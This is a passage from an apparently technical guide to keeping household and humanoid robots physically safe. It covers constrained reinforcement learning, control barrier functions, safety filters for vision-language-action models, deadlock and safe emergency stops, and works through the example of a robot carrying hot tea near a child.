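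The staged dangers mattered as much as the algorithm. When Zhang and colleagues trained the same way in simple one-room scenes without staged dangers, the safety cost of finding an object rose from 1.9 to 5.0, slightly higher than the penalty version's. When they gave the robots practically impossible tasks, FLaRe's cost averaged 72 per attempt and SafeVLA's averaged 2.2, so the constrained robot stayed fairly safe even when it was failing.

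The budget holds only in conditions like those in training. Changing the colours of walls, floors and other surfaces raised the constraint cost on the object-finding task from 1.9 to 3.1, above the budget of about 2.3. The team also ran a policy on a real two-armed robot, which avoided obstacles while picking up an object, but they showed this in videos and gave no violation rates.

SafeVLA still committed about eight violations per fetching attempt, which is within a budget of one-fifth of FLaRe's 43. *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) counted an attempt as successful only if it contained no violations. By that measure, SafeVLA succeeded in 59% of navigation attempts and 34% of fetching attempts in the paper's tests.

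Their own method uses the worst moment of an episode instead of the average cost. A second network, the safety critic, estimates the smallest safety margin the robot would have from now on if it acted as safely as possible. While that estimate is well above zero, training optimises only for the task. Otherwise, it optimises only for regaining safety. Training therefore applies no safety penalty if the robot is walking towards the child but can still stop in time. If the robot is moving too fast to stop, the points for delivering the tea no longer count.

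This raised violation-free success to 68% for navigation and 49% for fetching, again in simulation. When Tayal and Nambi used the same critic as a Lagrangian penalty on another navigation task, success fell from 54% to 33%. Separating the two goals seems to help, although about half of the fetching attempts still failed or broke a constraint.

### Constraints on a walking humanoid

SafeVLA's robot rolls on wheels and chooses from 20 preset actions, whereas a humanoid has to satisfy its constraints while controlling its balance and every joint. In *End-to-End Humanoid Robot Safe and Comfortable Locomotion Policy*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to walk among obstacles using a laser scanner. They set a minimum distance of 0.8 metres from any obstacle, with a violation budget of zero.

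Three policies each made ten simulated runs along a six-metre course. The policy with a reward penalty spent 1.7 seconds within 0.6 metres of an obstacle, the policy with a constraint on distance spent 1.2 seconds, and the full method spent 0.8 seconds. The full method assigns a cost before the robot is too close, if a step uses up too much of the remaining margin. If the robot may use at most a tenth of its margin per step and has 1 metre to spare, an action that leaves 0.85 metres incurs a cost, although the robot is still well clear.

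The advantage varied with the situation. Among moving simulated humanoids, the penalty policy succeeded in 56% of 30 trials, the distance constraint in 70% and the full method in 86%. Under a low-hanging obstacle, the plain distance constraint did better than the full method, at 90% against 83%. The full method also rewarded comfortable behaviour, such as keeping about 1.2 metres from people, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the earlier cost.

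For the tea, the 0.8-metre limit would need the same handover exception as rule 3. The results also show that a budget of zero does not produce zero violations. *VLSA* (2025) gives this as the reason for checking actions while the robot moves, arguing that reinforcement learning alone leaves safety dependent on a model's probabilistic outputs. Such a check can also enforce limits that a household adds after training. *Constrained Whole-Body Tracking for Humanoid Robots* (Morton, Mohnot and Pavone, 2026) addresses this case.

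A robot carrying tea also has to keep its hand steady while its legs react to the floor. *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues, 2026) limits joint acceleration on the G1 to 20 radians per second squared in the arms and 600 in the legs and waist. It also limits torque, joint speed and how abruptly the commands change.

DeCap enforces constraints without a multiplier by sometimes ending a training episode early, so that the policy loses all the reward it could still have earned. For the arms, the chance of ending the episode at any step starts to rise at 70% of a limit, reaches 50% at the limit and increases further beyond it. If an arm joint accelerates at 17 radians per second squared, 85% of its limit, the episode has a 37.5% chance of ending at that step. The policy therefore learns to keep some distance from the limit.

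In simulation, policies trained with ordinary reinforcement learning exceeded the acceleration and command limits in 5 to 8% of time steps. DeCap reduced this to between 0.10 and 0.16%. A carefully tuned smoothness penalty was nearly as good, at 0.15 to 0.31%, and followed speed commands slightly better. A stricter version of DeCap cut violations to 0.05% or less, but its average speed error grew from 0.30 to 0.35 metres per second.

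The difference was larger on the real robot, where the average acceleration of the arm joints was 3.82 with the smoothness penalty and 1.75 with DeCap. Panchal and colleagues then attached a 1.2 kg weight, heavier than most full mugs, to the right hand. The DeCap policy completed every run unaided, although it had never trained with a load. Under a comparison policy, an operator had to step in to keep the robot stable. Limits in physical units are therefore useful in practice, even though a good penalty can work almost as well in simulation. They reduce the jerky arm movements that could spill the tea, but they don't account for where people are.

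### Fewer accidents without anticipation

If a cost appears only when the robot collides with something, the robot gets no direct warning as it approaches. Vision-language models might provide that warning, because they can judge from an image that a crash is near. In September 2026, Tetteh and Fleming tested this idea on simulated vehicles in *Vision—Language Signals in Constrained RL*. They used CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, with descriptions such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier".

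The method added scores for desirable descriptions to the reward and used scores for undesirable ones in the update of λ. The baseline was Lagrangian training without these scores. Tetteh and Fleming called an episode a catastrophe if its cost exceeded four times the budget.

| Setting | Catastrophes without CLIP | Catastrophes with CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Driving, light traffic | 14.0% | 32.7% |
| Driving, medium traffic | 26.0% | 28.0% |
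| Driving, dense traffic | 31.6% | 19.4% |
| Car reaching a goal among hazards | 13.2% | 12.7% |

CLIP clearly helped only in dense traffic, and the rate more than doubled in light traffic. The size of the gain in dense traffic is uncertain, because two sets of training runs with the same settings differed by 8 percentage points there.

Tetteh and Fleming then tested whether CLIP detects danger early on a simulated racetrack. If it does, its danger score should rise in the steps before a collision. They checked windows from 1 to 40 steps and found no rise. If anything, the scores were lower before a collision than at other times.

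Even a perfect danger detector could not have given early warning, because the software averaged the scores over whole episodes before updating λ, which erased the order of events. The CLIP term was also very small, never exceeding 0.005, while the gap between cost and budget was typically about 15.

Some of the improvement in dense traffic may have come from driving less. With CLIP, 29% of episodes had no cost but very little reward, compared with 5% without it. On the racetrack, no policy completed any of the seven stages, and average cost rose almost in proportion to the distance travelled.

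A policy can therefore become safer without learning to anticipate danger. A home robot that waits by the kitchen door for most of the day will rarely bring tea near the child, so it will record few violations. A robot that anticipates danger slows down when the child turns towards its path, before the distance becomes too small. Both might record the same number of violations in an average week, but only the second would cope if the adult asked for tea five times during a children's party. To tell them apart, engineers can compare violations per delivery and check whether the robot changes course before the danger is close.

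The experiment tested only whether CLIP's scores anticipate collisions, but a policy could still learn to brake early from its other inputs. Tetteh and Fleming also did not measure early warning in the driving tests where the safety gain appeared. *SafeDojo* (2026) addresses anticipation more directly. It trains a VLA with a model that predicts future video from the robot's actions, and constrains the safety costs this model predicts.

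A policy that accomplishes little is not reliably safe, because a clumsy robot can knock things over while failing at its task. In *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), a benchmark of several vision-language-action models, the weaker models were not safer. Unsafe behaviour occurred in 54% of the failures of ACT, a weak model, and in 29% of the failures of OpenVLA-oft, a stronger one.

### How constrained training goes wrong

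An average budget can permit rare, severe harm. Suppose one policy comes slightly too close to the child in one delivery out of ten, at a cost of 1, while another spills tea on the child in one delivery out of a hundred, at a cost of 10. Both average 0.1 per delivery, so both satisfy the same budget. If every violation costs 1, as in SafeVLA, even a policy that scalds the child in one delivery out of ten would satisfy it. Zhang and colleagues checked whether a few episodes were far worse than the rest, and found that SafeVLA's worst episodes cost about one thirty-fifth as much as FLaRe's. They suggest that future training should constrain the average cost of the worst episodes. In the example, the worst 1% of deliveries have an average cost of 1 for the policy that comes too close and 10 for the one that spills.

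The cost may also leave out something people care about. None of the five types of violation in SafeVLA involves a person, so a robot could pass hot tea over a child's head without incurring a cost, provided it hit nothing. To train rule 3, engineers would have to simulate a hot mug and a child, and add a cost whenever the clearance falls below 0.4 metres. Rule 4 is harder to train because the simulated adult would need to give, refuse and withdraw consent.

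Adding different kinds of violation into one total can hide an increase in one of them. SafeVLA reduced corner violations from 7.8 to 0.5 per attempt compared with FLaRe, but contact with dangerous equipment rose from 0.02 to 0.065. The contact figures are too small to prove a trend, but a total that counts a bumped wall and a touched stove equally would fall even if stove contacts really had tripled. A separate limit for each kind of harm would reveal the increase.

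Training figures leave out any kind of violation that the constraints don't cover, so someone has to look for it in the robot's behaviour. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 examine recordings and propose new kinds of violation, such as knocking objects down or spinning on the spot. SafeVLA also had far fewer of these than FLaRe, at 0.5 per attempt compared to 11. But the original five categories already covered more than 95% of these events, so the test provides little evidence about harms outside those categories.

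Some violations are too rare for the policy to learn from. If a child runs into the robot's path once in 10,000 deliveries and the robot hits the child half the time, the average is 0.00005 collisions per delivery, far below a budget of 0.1. The multiplier then falls to zero and training stops penalising collisions. A multiplier near zero alongside collisions in staged tests is a sign of this problem. Tayal and Nambi's critic has a related weakness, because it needs enough experience close to danger. Staging more dangerous encounters helps, as it did for SafeVLA, but a budget of 0.1 then allows one violation in ten staged encounters rather than one in ten ordinary deliveries.

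Simulated people may not behave like real ones. A policy trained among people who walk steadily at 1 metre per second can learn to leave just enough room for them. It would look safe in simulation but brake too late at home for a child running twice as fast. Comparing how close people come to the robot in simulation and in supervised real trials can expose the difference. In Wang and colleagues' real-world test, the robot avoided a person who suddenly approached from behind, but a demonstration like this cannot represent the ways children move.

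Demonstrations can also contain unsafe habits. SPOC learned by imitating shortest paths, which tend to pass close to corners, and corner violations made up more than half of its cost when searching for objects. The demonstrations plausibly caused this, though no experiment shows that they did. Corner violations remained about as frequent after training with FLaRe for task success alone. A habit learned from demonstrations shows up before reinforcement learning begins, so engineers should measure violations in the imitation-trained policy first. They can also measure the clearance in every recording and remove those in which the operator carried the mug too close to someone.

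## Correcting unsafe actions while the robot moves

Constrained training reduces violations but doesn't eliminate them, and it cannot cover a limit that the household sets after training. A safety filter helps with both problems by checking every action the policy proposes before the motors carry it out. If the action is safe, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise, it substitutes the closest action that keeps the robot safe.

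To correct unsafe actions, the filter needs a measure of how safe the current state is and a model of how each action would change that measure.

### From a boundary to a speed limit

Rule 2 requires the robot to slow as it nears a person. Suppose the household wants the robot's hand to stay at least 0.5 metres from anyone who has not reached for the mug. If x is the distance in metres from the hand to the person, the safety measure can be h = x − 0.5. It is positive outside the 0.5-metre boundary, zero on it and negative inside.

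Forbidding only negative values of h would act too late, because a moving hand cannot stop the instant it reaches the boundary. A control barrier function (CBF) is a measure like h combined with a limit on how fast it may fall:

ḣ ≥ −αh

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes, and α is a positive number that the engineer chooses. Far from the boundary, h is large and is allowed to fall quickly, but on the boundary h is zero and must not fall.

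This condition keeps a hand that starts outside the boundary from crossing it, a property control engineers call forward invariance. If h falls as fast as the condition allows, then ḣ = −αh and h(t) = h(0)·e^(−αt), which approaches zero but never reaches it. If h falls more slowly, it stays above this curve.

If the person sits still and the hand approaches at speed v, then ḣ = −v, and the condition becomes

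v ≤ α(x − 0.5)

With α = 2 per second and the hand 0.7 metres away, the limit is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 m/s. If the policy requests 0.8 m/s, the filter halves it. One second later, the hand is 0.53 metres from the person and approaching at about 0.05 m/s.

The value of α determines how late and how hard the robot slows. A hand that follows the limit exactly decelerates at α·v. With α = 2, a hand moving at 0.8 m/s starts slowing 0.9 metres from the person, at 1.6 m/s². This is less than the 2 m/s² that lifts the tea about 8 millimetres up the side of the mug. With α = 10, the hand would stay at full speed until 8 centimetres from the boundary, then brake at 8 m/s², lifting the tea by more than 3 centimetres. Keeping the deceleration below 2 m/s² therefore limits α to 2.5 per second.

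### The optimisation at each step

A real hand moves in three dimensions, so the action is a velocity vector u, and the filter solves a small optimisation problem at every step:

minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to ∇h · u ≥ −αh

The vector ∇h points in the direction that increases h fastest, which here is straight away from the person, and ∇h · u is the rate at which the action u would change h. The problem of minimising a squared distance under linear constraints is called a quadratic program, and computers solve small ones very quickly.

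With one constraint, a formula gives the corrected velocity. If the proposed velocity breaks the condition, the filter adds just enough velocity away from the person to satisfy it. For example, if the policy proposes 0.8 m/s towards the adult and 0.3 m/s sideways, the filter reduces the velocity towards the adult to 0.4 m/s and leaves the sideways velocity unchanged. Further constraints can cover the child, the other hand or the robot's elbows.

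### Sensing error, delay and braking

The limit of 0.4 m/s applies only if the robot knows the distance exactly. If the measurement may be wrong by 0.1 metres, a reading of 0.7 metres could mean a real distance of 0.6, and the limit falls to 0.2 m/s. With the 0.21-metre error that Bricher and Müller measured for pose estimation, the real distance could be 0.49 metres, and the filter would make the hand back away from a person who had not moved.

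Delay has a similar effect. If the reading is 0.3 seconds old and the hand has been approaching at speed v the whole time, it is now 0.3v metres closer than measured. The condition becomes v ≤ 2(0.7 − 0.3v − 0.5), which gives v ≤ 0.25 m/s.

The person's own movement also counts, because h depends on how fast the gap closes, whoever closes it.

| What the filter allows for | Fastest approach at a measured 0.7 m |
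|---|---|
| Exact, instant measurement of a still person | 0.40 m/s |
| Distance error of 0.1 m | 0.20 m/s |
| Delay of 0.3 s | 0.25 m/s |
| Both the error and the delay | 0.13 m/s |
| Person leaning forward at 0.3 m/s, no error or delay | 0.10 m/s |

All these limits treat speed as something the controller can set at once. Suppose instead that a door hides the adult, and the robot first detects them when its hand is 0.7 metres away and already moving at 0.8 m/s. The hand can't drop to 0.4 m/s instantly. The engineer can allow for this by subtracting the braking distance from the safety measure, with b as the hardest braking available:

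h_b = x − 0.5 − v²/(2b)

With b = 2 m/s², h_b is 0.2 − 0.16 = 0.04, so the hand can still stop 4 centimetres short of the boundary. The action is now an acceleration a, and h_b changes at the rate −v − v·a/b. Full braking (a = −b) makes this rate zero, so it satisfies the condition whenever h_b is not negative. In the example, the condition requires −0.8 − 0.4a ≥ −0.08, so the hand must brake at 1.8 m/s² or more.

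With a reaction delay of 0.3 seconds, the hand would travel another 24 centimetres before it began to brake and would stop 20 centimetres inside the boundary. To stop in time from 0.7 metres with that delay, the hand could move at no more than 0.48 m/s.

The filter must also run often enough to stop the robot before it crosses a boundary. At 20 checks a second, a hand moving at 0.4 m/s covers 2 centimetres between checks. If the filter ran only every 0.6 seconds, the hand would cover 24 centimetres and cross a boundary 20 centimetres away before the next check.

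### Shields, predictive filters and reachability

A barrier function needs a quantity that changes smoothly, so it does not suit a rule about consent. For rules about the order of events, engineers can instead build a shield from a temporal logic formula. Software turns the formula into a small state machine that tracks what has happened so far. For rule 4, on consent, the states might be "not asked", "agreed" and "withdrawn", and the shield removes any action that involves touching the adult unless the state is "agreed".

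A shield also has to remove actions that are harmless now but leave the robot with only forbidden choices later. For example, the robot might carry the mug into a dead end between the sofa and the wall when the child could block the way out. The software finds such actions by working backwards from every violation through the graph of possible states. Safety Chip, which the survey *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) lists among runtime safety layers, checks a planner's proposed actions against temporal rules, blocks violations and prompts the planner again. Shields suit rules 4 and 5, where the robot chooses among a few distinct actions, but they work badly for arm movements because the software would have to divide the space of positions and speeds into a huge number of cells.

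A predictive filter simulates the next few seconds. It searches for a sequence of actions that starts with the proposed one, satisfies every constraint and ends in a state where the robot can safely remain. If no such sequence exists, the filter picks a safe sequence whose first action is as close as possible to the proposed one.

Prediction helps most when paths cross. Suppose the child walks at 1 m/s towards a point 2 metres ahead, and the robot's hand moves at 0.8 m/s towards the same point from 1.6 metres away at a right angle. They will meet in two seconds. The gap is 2.56 metres and closes at 1.28 m/s, so a barrier with α = 2 does not intervene for 1.1 seconds, when the gap is down to 1.14 metres. A predictive filter with a two-second horizon detects the collision immediately and can slow the hand slightly instead of braking it. However, it needs more computation, and its forecast fails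 if the child turns round.

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the states from which harm can no longer be avoided. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, define the value V(s) of a state s as the smallest safety margin the robot will ever have from that state on, if it acts as safely as possible. The value satisfies

V(s) = min{ h(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }

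where f(s, a) is the state that action a leads to. The margin from here on is either the present one or the best that the next state can offer, whichever is smaller. If V is negative, the robot will cross the boundary whatever it does.

For a hand approaching a still person, V is the braking measure h_b from above. A hand 0.62 metres away and moving at 0.8 m/s is 12 centimetres outside the boundary, but V is 0.12 − 0.16 = −0.04, so the hand will stop 4 centimetres inside it. Tayal and Nambi's safety critic estimates the same kind of value during training.

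A reachability filter can wait until the last safe moment to override the policy, so it interferes less than a cautious barrier. But it must then brake fully, which could spill the tea. The exact calculation also becomes impossible for complex robots. With 100 grid points per variable, a hand described by distance and speed needs 10,000 points, while an arm with seven joints has 14 variables and needs 10²⁸. Neural networks can approximate V for such robots, but the filter is then only as reliable as the approximation.

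### Adding a filter to a VLA

A barrier needs positions and shapes, which a VLA's camera images don't give directly. *VLSA* describes a filter called AEGIS that obtains them without retraining the VLA. A vision-language model uses the instruction and the image to identify the one obstacle most likely to be in the way, such as a red milk carton. A detector locates that object in the image, and depth cameras turn it into a 3D point cloud. AEGIS wraps the obstacle and the robot's gripper in ellipsoids, uses the gap between them as h, and solves the quadratic program at each step.

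The tests used SafeLIBERO, a simulated benchmark of 1,600 attempts at household manipulation tasks with added obstacles. With the VLA π0.5 free to move and rotate the gripper, AEGIS raised the share of attempts without a collision from 17.1% to 68.9%. Task success also rose, from 57.8% to 67.5%, partly because the unfiltered arm often knocked over obstacles that then hid the target object. The optimisation took 0.356 milliseconds per step.

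On the longest tasks, however, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. *VLSA* reports that a correction can push the arm into positions that were rare in the VLA's training data, such as unusually high ones, and that the policy may then behave erratically and never return to the task. So a filter that prevents a collision can cause a failure several seconds later.

Identifying obstacles takes too long to repeat at every step, so filters of this kind usually do it once, at the start. This works if the obstacle stays still, like a milk carton, but not if it moves, as a child might. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, found a faster way to tell targets from obstacles. Inside a VLA, components called attention heads weight different parts of the image, and one head in π0.5 consistently gave the most weight to the object the arm was about to approach. Their filter, KNOWS,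 takes that object as the target and treats all the others as obstacles. A lightweight tracker updates their positions at every step. If no object clearly gets the most weight, the filter treats everything as an obstacle, and if no safe action exists, it triggers an emergency stop.

Park and colleagues added moving obstacles to SafeLIBERO and compared KNOWS with a filter that took the obstacle's exact starting position from the simulator and never updated it. The averages below weight the benchmark's four groups of tasks equally.

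| | Fixed obstacles: collisions | Fixed obstacles: success without collision | Moving obstacles: collisions | Moving obstacles: success without collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 82% | 16% | 76% | 21% |
| Obstacle located once | 21% | 59% | 71% | 26% |
| KNOWS | 27% | 57% | 27% | 56% |

A filter that used outdated obstacle positions was hardly better than no filter. Collisions fell from 70.8% to 26.9%, which Park and colleagues describe as a 43% improvement. That figure is in percentage points, and the relative reduction is 62%. KNOWS did slightly worse than the other filter with fixed obstacles, where the exact starting positions that filter used never went out of date.

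Each step took 49 milliseconds, just within the 50 available at 20 steps a second. Reading the attention head took 0.8 milliseconds and solving the quadratic program took 11 milliseconds. Most of the rest was spent detecting and locating objects, so perception limits how fast such a filter can run.

Neither design would work unchanged in the living room. AEGIS protects against a single obstacle, but the robot has to avoid both the adult and the child. KNOWS removes the target from the list of obstacles, and during the handover the target is the adult's hand. The adult would lose the filter's protection just as the hot mug arrived. A home version would need to keep people on the list at all times and impose a lower speed limit instead of banning contact.

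### Barriers for hazards that depend on meaning

Geometry is enough to keep a gripper off a milk carton. Rule 3 also depends on what the robot is carrying, because passing cold water over a child is acceptable but passing hot tea is not. A semantic barrier adds this kind of information. Lukas Brunke and colleagues built one of the early examples. Park and colleagues describe it as enforcing semantic constraints through control barrier functions without modifying the policy.

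In the tea example, the planner's label "hot" could activate the measure h = d_child − 0.4, where d_child is the horizontal distance in metres between the mug and the child. With α = 2, a mug 0.6 metres from the child could approach at up to 0.4 m/s, and a mug 0.4 metres away could not move any closer.

Some hazards depend on the whole movement and not on a distance. Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *CSF*, work with motion generators, networks that turn a sentence into a whole-body movement for a humanoid. Kicking a ball and kicking a person can require nearly the same movement. For each rule, the generator itself produces an unsafe reference movement, such as striking someone, and a safe alternative. The filter then measures how far the current movement x lies along the line from the safe one to the unsafe one:

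m(x) = −⟨x − x_safe, x_unsafe − x_safe⟩ / ‖x_unsafe − x_safe‖

This margin is zero at the safe reference and becomes more negative as the movement approaches the unsafe reference, so it can serve as h. A rule becomes active when the command or the camera indicates a person, child or animal that the rule protects.

Given the prompt "Throw a forward punch", a real Unitree G1 humanoid punched at an object but made a harmless movement when a person was present. In another trial, a person came into view after the robot had begun a punch or kick, and the robot did not complete it. In simulation with four generators, the filter cut dangerous movements by 80 to 90% and preserved 88 to 100% of the harmless ones.

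In those simulations, Yang and colleagues told the software who was in the scene, so the figures leave out detection errors. The real-world trials were demonstrations and didn't report failure rates. The filter corrects the robot's posture but not where it walks, so it could stop a punch and still let the robot walk into someone. The filter would be harder to apply to rule 4 than to violence. Corrections spoiled more harmless movement in generators that represented safe and unsafe movements similarly, and reaching for a wrist resembles offering a mug much more than a punch resembles a neutral walk.

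Each of these filters needs an engineer to set up the barrier or a list of rules. Tabbara and colleagues tested whether one learned filter could accept the constraint as a sentence, such as "avoid the milk box". They trained a critic to estimate the reachability value from camera images, the robot's joint positions and the sentence. When the value of a proposed action is too low, the filter samples alternatives and picks the closest one that the critic rates as safe.

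In one task, a simulated arm moved a block past objects it was told to avoid. The filter reduced collisions from 76% to 46% of attempts, but task success fell from 100% to 40%. Giving the filter exact object positions instead of images raised success to 60% but left collisions at 46%, so poor vision was not the main cause of the remaining collisions. In a wiping task, collisions fell only from 84% to 72%, while the share of dirt removed fell from 62% to 6%.

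The filter responded to the wording. When the arm headed for an obstacle named in the sentence, it hit the obstacle in 26% of attempts, compared with 74% for an object the sentence did not mention. With objects new to the filter, the collision rate for the named obstacle doubled to 52%. Tabbara and colleagues state that the filter provides no guarantees. For now, a written rule works better when it supplies labels and numbers for an explicit barrier than when it is fed directly into a learned one.

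They also tested whether vision-language models could define failure. The best of eleven, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, correctly classified 95% of safe images but detected only 56% of the failures, and most of the others detected even fewer. A filter needs to err towards flagging failures, since a missed scald is worse than an unnecessary pause.

### Guiding the movement while the VLA generates it

Many VLAs generate movements by flow matching, in which the network refines random numbers into a short trajectory over several passes. An ordinary filter corrects the finished action, so the policy cannot adapt the rest of the movement.

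*Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) applies the barrier between passes instead. After a pass, the software checks the whole trajectory, makes the smallest correction that satisfies the constraints, and returns the result to the network for the next pass. If the mug's path crosses the child's space, the correction bends the path away, and the next pass can adjust the approach to the armchair to fit. This should reduce the erratic behaviour that *VLSA* found after corrections. But a later pass can undo part of a correction, so a robot near people would still need a check on the final action. *Barrier-Constrained Guidance For Real-time Asynchronous VLA Execution* (2026) applies barrier guidance to VLAs that compute their next movement while the robot carries out the previous one.

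Gemini Robotics 2.5, which Google DeepMind announced in November 2026, also uses guidance at inference time (while the model runs). The reported gains in safe task completion are 33% near obstacles and 43% near people. It is unclear from the percentages alone whether these gains are relative or in percentage points. If the model without guidance safely completed half of its tasks near people, a relative gain of 43% would bring it to about 72%, while a gain of 43 points would bring it to 93%.

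The guided model's rate cannot exceed 100%, so without guidance the model safely completed at most 70% of its tasks near people if the gain is relative, and at most 57% if it is in percentage points. At least three in ten attempts near people were therefore unsafe or incomplete without guidance. The gain is substantial on either reading, but a household would need to know how many unsafe attempts remain.

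### What the guarantee depends on

*VLSA* includes a proof that the gripper will never hit the obstacle, yet 31% of the attempts with full movement ended in a collision. The proof is sound, but it assumes that AEGIS has identified the right obstacle and that the ellipsoids fully enclose both objects. *VLSA* attributes the remaining collisions mainly to perception errors, such as the vision-language model naming the wrong object or the software underestimating an obstacle's size. To remove stray points, AEGIS discards the 20% of points farthest from the object's centre, which works for a carton but could also discard the points on a child's outstretched arm.

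The model of motion can also be wrong. In the SafeLIBERO tests, AEGIS assumes that the gripper moves exactly as commanded and that the obstacle stays still. A humanoid's arm lags behind its commands. If the hand in the earlier example takes 0.3 seconds to respond, the right limit is 0.25 m/s, but a filter that ignores the lag permits 0.4 m/s. On a walking robot, the filter must also leave the legs free to keep the robot balanced.

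Even if sensing and motion are perfect, the engineer may have chosen the wrong safe set. AEGIS and KNOWS constrain only the gripper, so the robot's elbow can hit someone without violating any constraint. A barrier on the mug's position does not limit its tilt, so a correctly positioned mug can still spill tea on the rug or the child's feet. The guarantee also assumes that the robot starts in a safe state. If the child crawls out from behind the armchair 0.3 metres from the hand, h is already negative, and the filter can only make the robot move back towards safety.

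Anyone who claims that a filter is "provably safe" should therefore list the assumptions behind the proof and measure how often each one fails. In the living room example, that means measuring how often the robot fails to detect a person, how far off its distance estimates are and how late its hand responds. The largest errors matter more than the average, because one bad estimate can put the mug above the child.

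### Filtering compared with constrained training

Suppose the child sits on the direct line between the kitchen and the armchair. A policy trained without constraints may propose the straight route at every step. The filter, which corrects only the next movement, will then slow the robot and stop it in front of the child. A policy trained with a constraint against coming too close can learn to take a route round the child from the start.

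A filter applies a new limit immediately, without retraining. It also acts on every step, whereas a training budget limits only an average. But a filter needs an explicit position for every hazard, which training does not, and it cannot protect anyone the sensors missed.

Existing results do not show which approach prevents more harm. *VLSA* compares AEGIS only with VLAs that had no safety training, and SafeVLA's tests used a different robot and different tasks. A home robot should still have both, because a policy that already keeps its distance gives the filter less to correct, and the filter catches some of the unsafe actions that training did not prevent.

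A safety filter and a learned policy can also work together during training. Yang and colleagues cite CBF-RL, which filters the robot's actions while it learns so that the policy learns to follow the constraints itself. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) trains VLAs on diverse demonstrations to prepare them for deployment with safety filters, which could help them recover after a correction. A policy that has always had a filter may come to depend on it. Engineers can check for this by switching the filter off in simulation and counting the violations.

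Developers should also record how often the filter intervenes in normal use. In Tabbara and colleagues' block-moving task, the filter overrode the controller in 18% of time steps. A rate that high suggests the controller is unsuited to the task, even if nobody gets hurt.

### Over-caution and deadlock

A robot usually becomes over-cautious because reasonable margins add up. A boundary of 0.5 metres plus an allowance of 0.21 metres for sensing error keeps the robot's hand 0.71 metres from everyone. If the only route runs between the adult's chair and a child on the rug, the hand needs a gap of at least 1.42 metres. More accurate sensing would make the robot more useful without reducing anyone's protection, which a smaller boundary would do.

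The boundary also needs rule 3's handover exception, so that a speed limit of 0.28 m/s replaces it once the adult reaches for the mug. If the adult pulls back while the robot's hand is 0.3 metres away, restoring the boundary at once makes h = −0.2, and the filter forces the hand to retreat at 0.4 m/s. Restoring the boundary gradually would avoid jerking a full mug.

In a deadlock, the policy and the filter both work as designed, but the robot makes no progress. If the child stands exactly between the hand and the armchair, the policy keeps outputting forward motion and the filter keeps removing it. The policy's output has no sideways component, so the robot stands still until the child moves, even though there may be plenty of room to go round.

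The filter cannot solve this alone, because standing still satisfies every constraint. A simple remedy is to time how long the filter has been cancelling most of the proposed movement. After, say, three seconds, it could report to the planner that the child is blocking the route, and the planner could choose another route or ask the child to move. A predictive filter with a long enough horizon might find the detour itself. Small random movements can also break a deadlock, but they risk spilling the hot tea.

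Sometimes no action satisfies every constraint. Suppose the hand is halfway between the adult and the child when they move to within 0.9 metres of each other. The hand is now 0.45 metres from both, and the filter requires it to move away from both simultaneously. The hand could get clear by moving sideways, but that changes neither distance at first, so the quadratic program has no solution.

Engineers can handle such cases by letting the filter break a constraint at a high price. They add a slack variable s, which measures the size of the violation:

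minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² + M·s² subject to ∇h · u ≥ −αh − s

With a large M, the filter uses slack only when necessary. Each person can have a separate slack variable, and a larger M for the child makes the hand move away from the child first. Slack keeps the robot responsive, but it turns a hard constraint into a soft one when people are closest, so the filter should log every use of it.

The alternative is to stop, as KNOWS does when it finds no safe action. This is usually a sensible default for an arm bolted to a table. Stopping does not help if the child is running towards the robot at 2 m/s, because the gap keeps closing after the hand has stopped. At 0.7 metres, the barrier would require the hand to retreat at 1.6 m/s, which would throw the tea out of the mug. A humanoid may also fall if it freezes mid-step.

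## Stopping safely when the robot has to balance

An emergency stop on an industrial arm usually cuts the power, and brakes then hold the joints in place without electricity or software. A two-legged robot needs power to balance, so cutting the power makes it fall over. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "fail-passive gap" for this mismatch between walking robots and machine safety standards, which assume that a machine without power is harmless.

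A humanoid that locks its joints to stop can still topple, like a person who freezes in mid-stride. An IEEE study group on humanoids warns that engineers must generally assume a locked pose is unstable (Prather and Keller, 2025, *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*).

A 60 kg robot whose centre of mass drops 0.7 metres releases 60 × 9.8 × 0.7 ≈ 410 joules. That is about 250 times the 1.6 joules that the chest absorbed at the speed limit calculated for rule 1. To estimate how fast the robot's head would be moving, treat the robot as a stiff, uniform pole of length L that pivots at its feet. After it has tipped through an angle θ, its top moves at

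v = √(3gL(1 − cos θ))

Prather and Keller put the average height of current humanoids at 1.63 metres. If a pole of that height toppled, its tip would hit the head of a one-metre-tall child standing 1.3 metres away at about 4.3 m/s. That is nearly thirty times the 0.15 m/s limit for a light arm touching an adult's face. A robot that buckles at the knees would probably hit more slowly, but its weight, about 590 N, could then pin the child to the floor.

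### What the robot should do when someone says "stop"

A workable version of Rule 5 requires the robot to abandon its task at once, reach a balanced stand within a set time, and stay there until an adult lets it continue. The rule cannot require every joint to stop moving, because a robot with one foot in the air has to finish its step, and even standing still takes constant small corrections.

Ding and colleagues at Siemens measured how long a Unitree G1 humanoid takes to stop when someone enters the work cell where it is moving small cubes. A light curtain detects the person, and a safety controller sends the stop signal by radio. The signal takes roughly 0.1 seconds to reach the robot, which then needs 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to stop. Their worst case of about 1.1 seconds assumes normal radio delays. If the link uses the full time allowed before it counts as lost, the total is nearly 1.3 seconds.

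They also cut the link in four different ways, three times each. In all 12 trials, the robot reached a balanced stand in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. This is encouraging but weak evidence of reliability, because if one stop in ten ended in a fall, 12 trials would still all succeed 28% of the time.

A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 2.1 metres in 1.3 seconds. The separation distance of 1.74 metres calculated earlier assumed a stop in 0.7 seconds, so it would be too short for this robot. A spoken "stop" takes even longer, so the household also needs a button that triggers the balanced stand without going through the planner. A separate power switch is still useful once the robot is sitting or lying down, or if its motors are pressing someone against the furniture.

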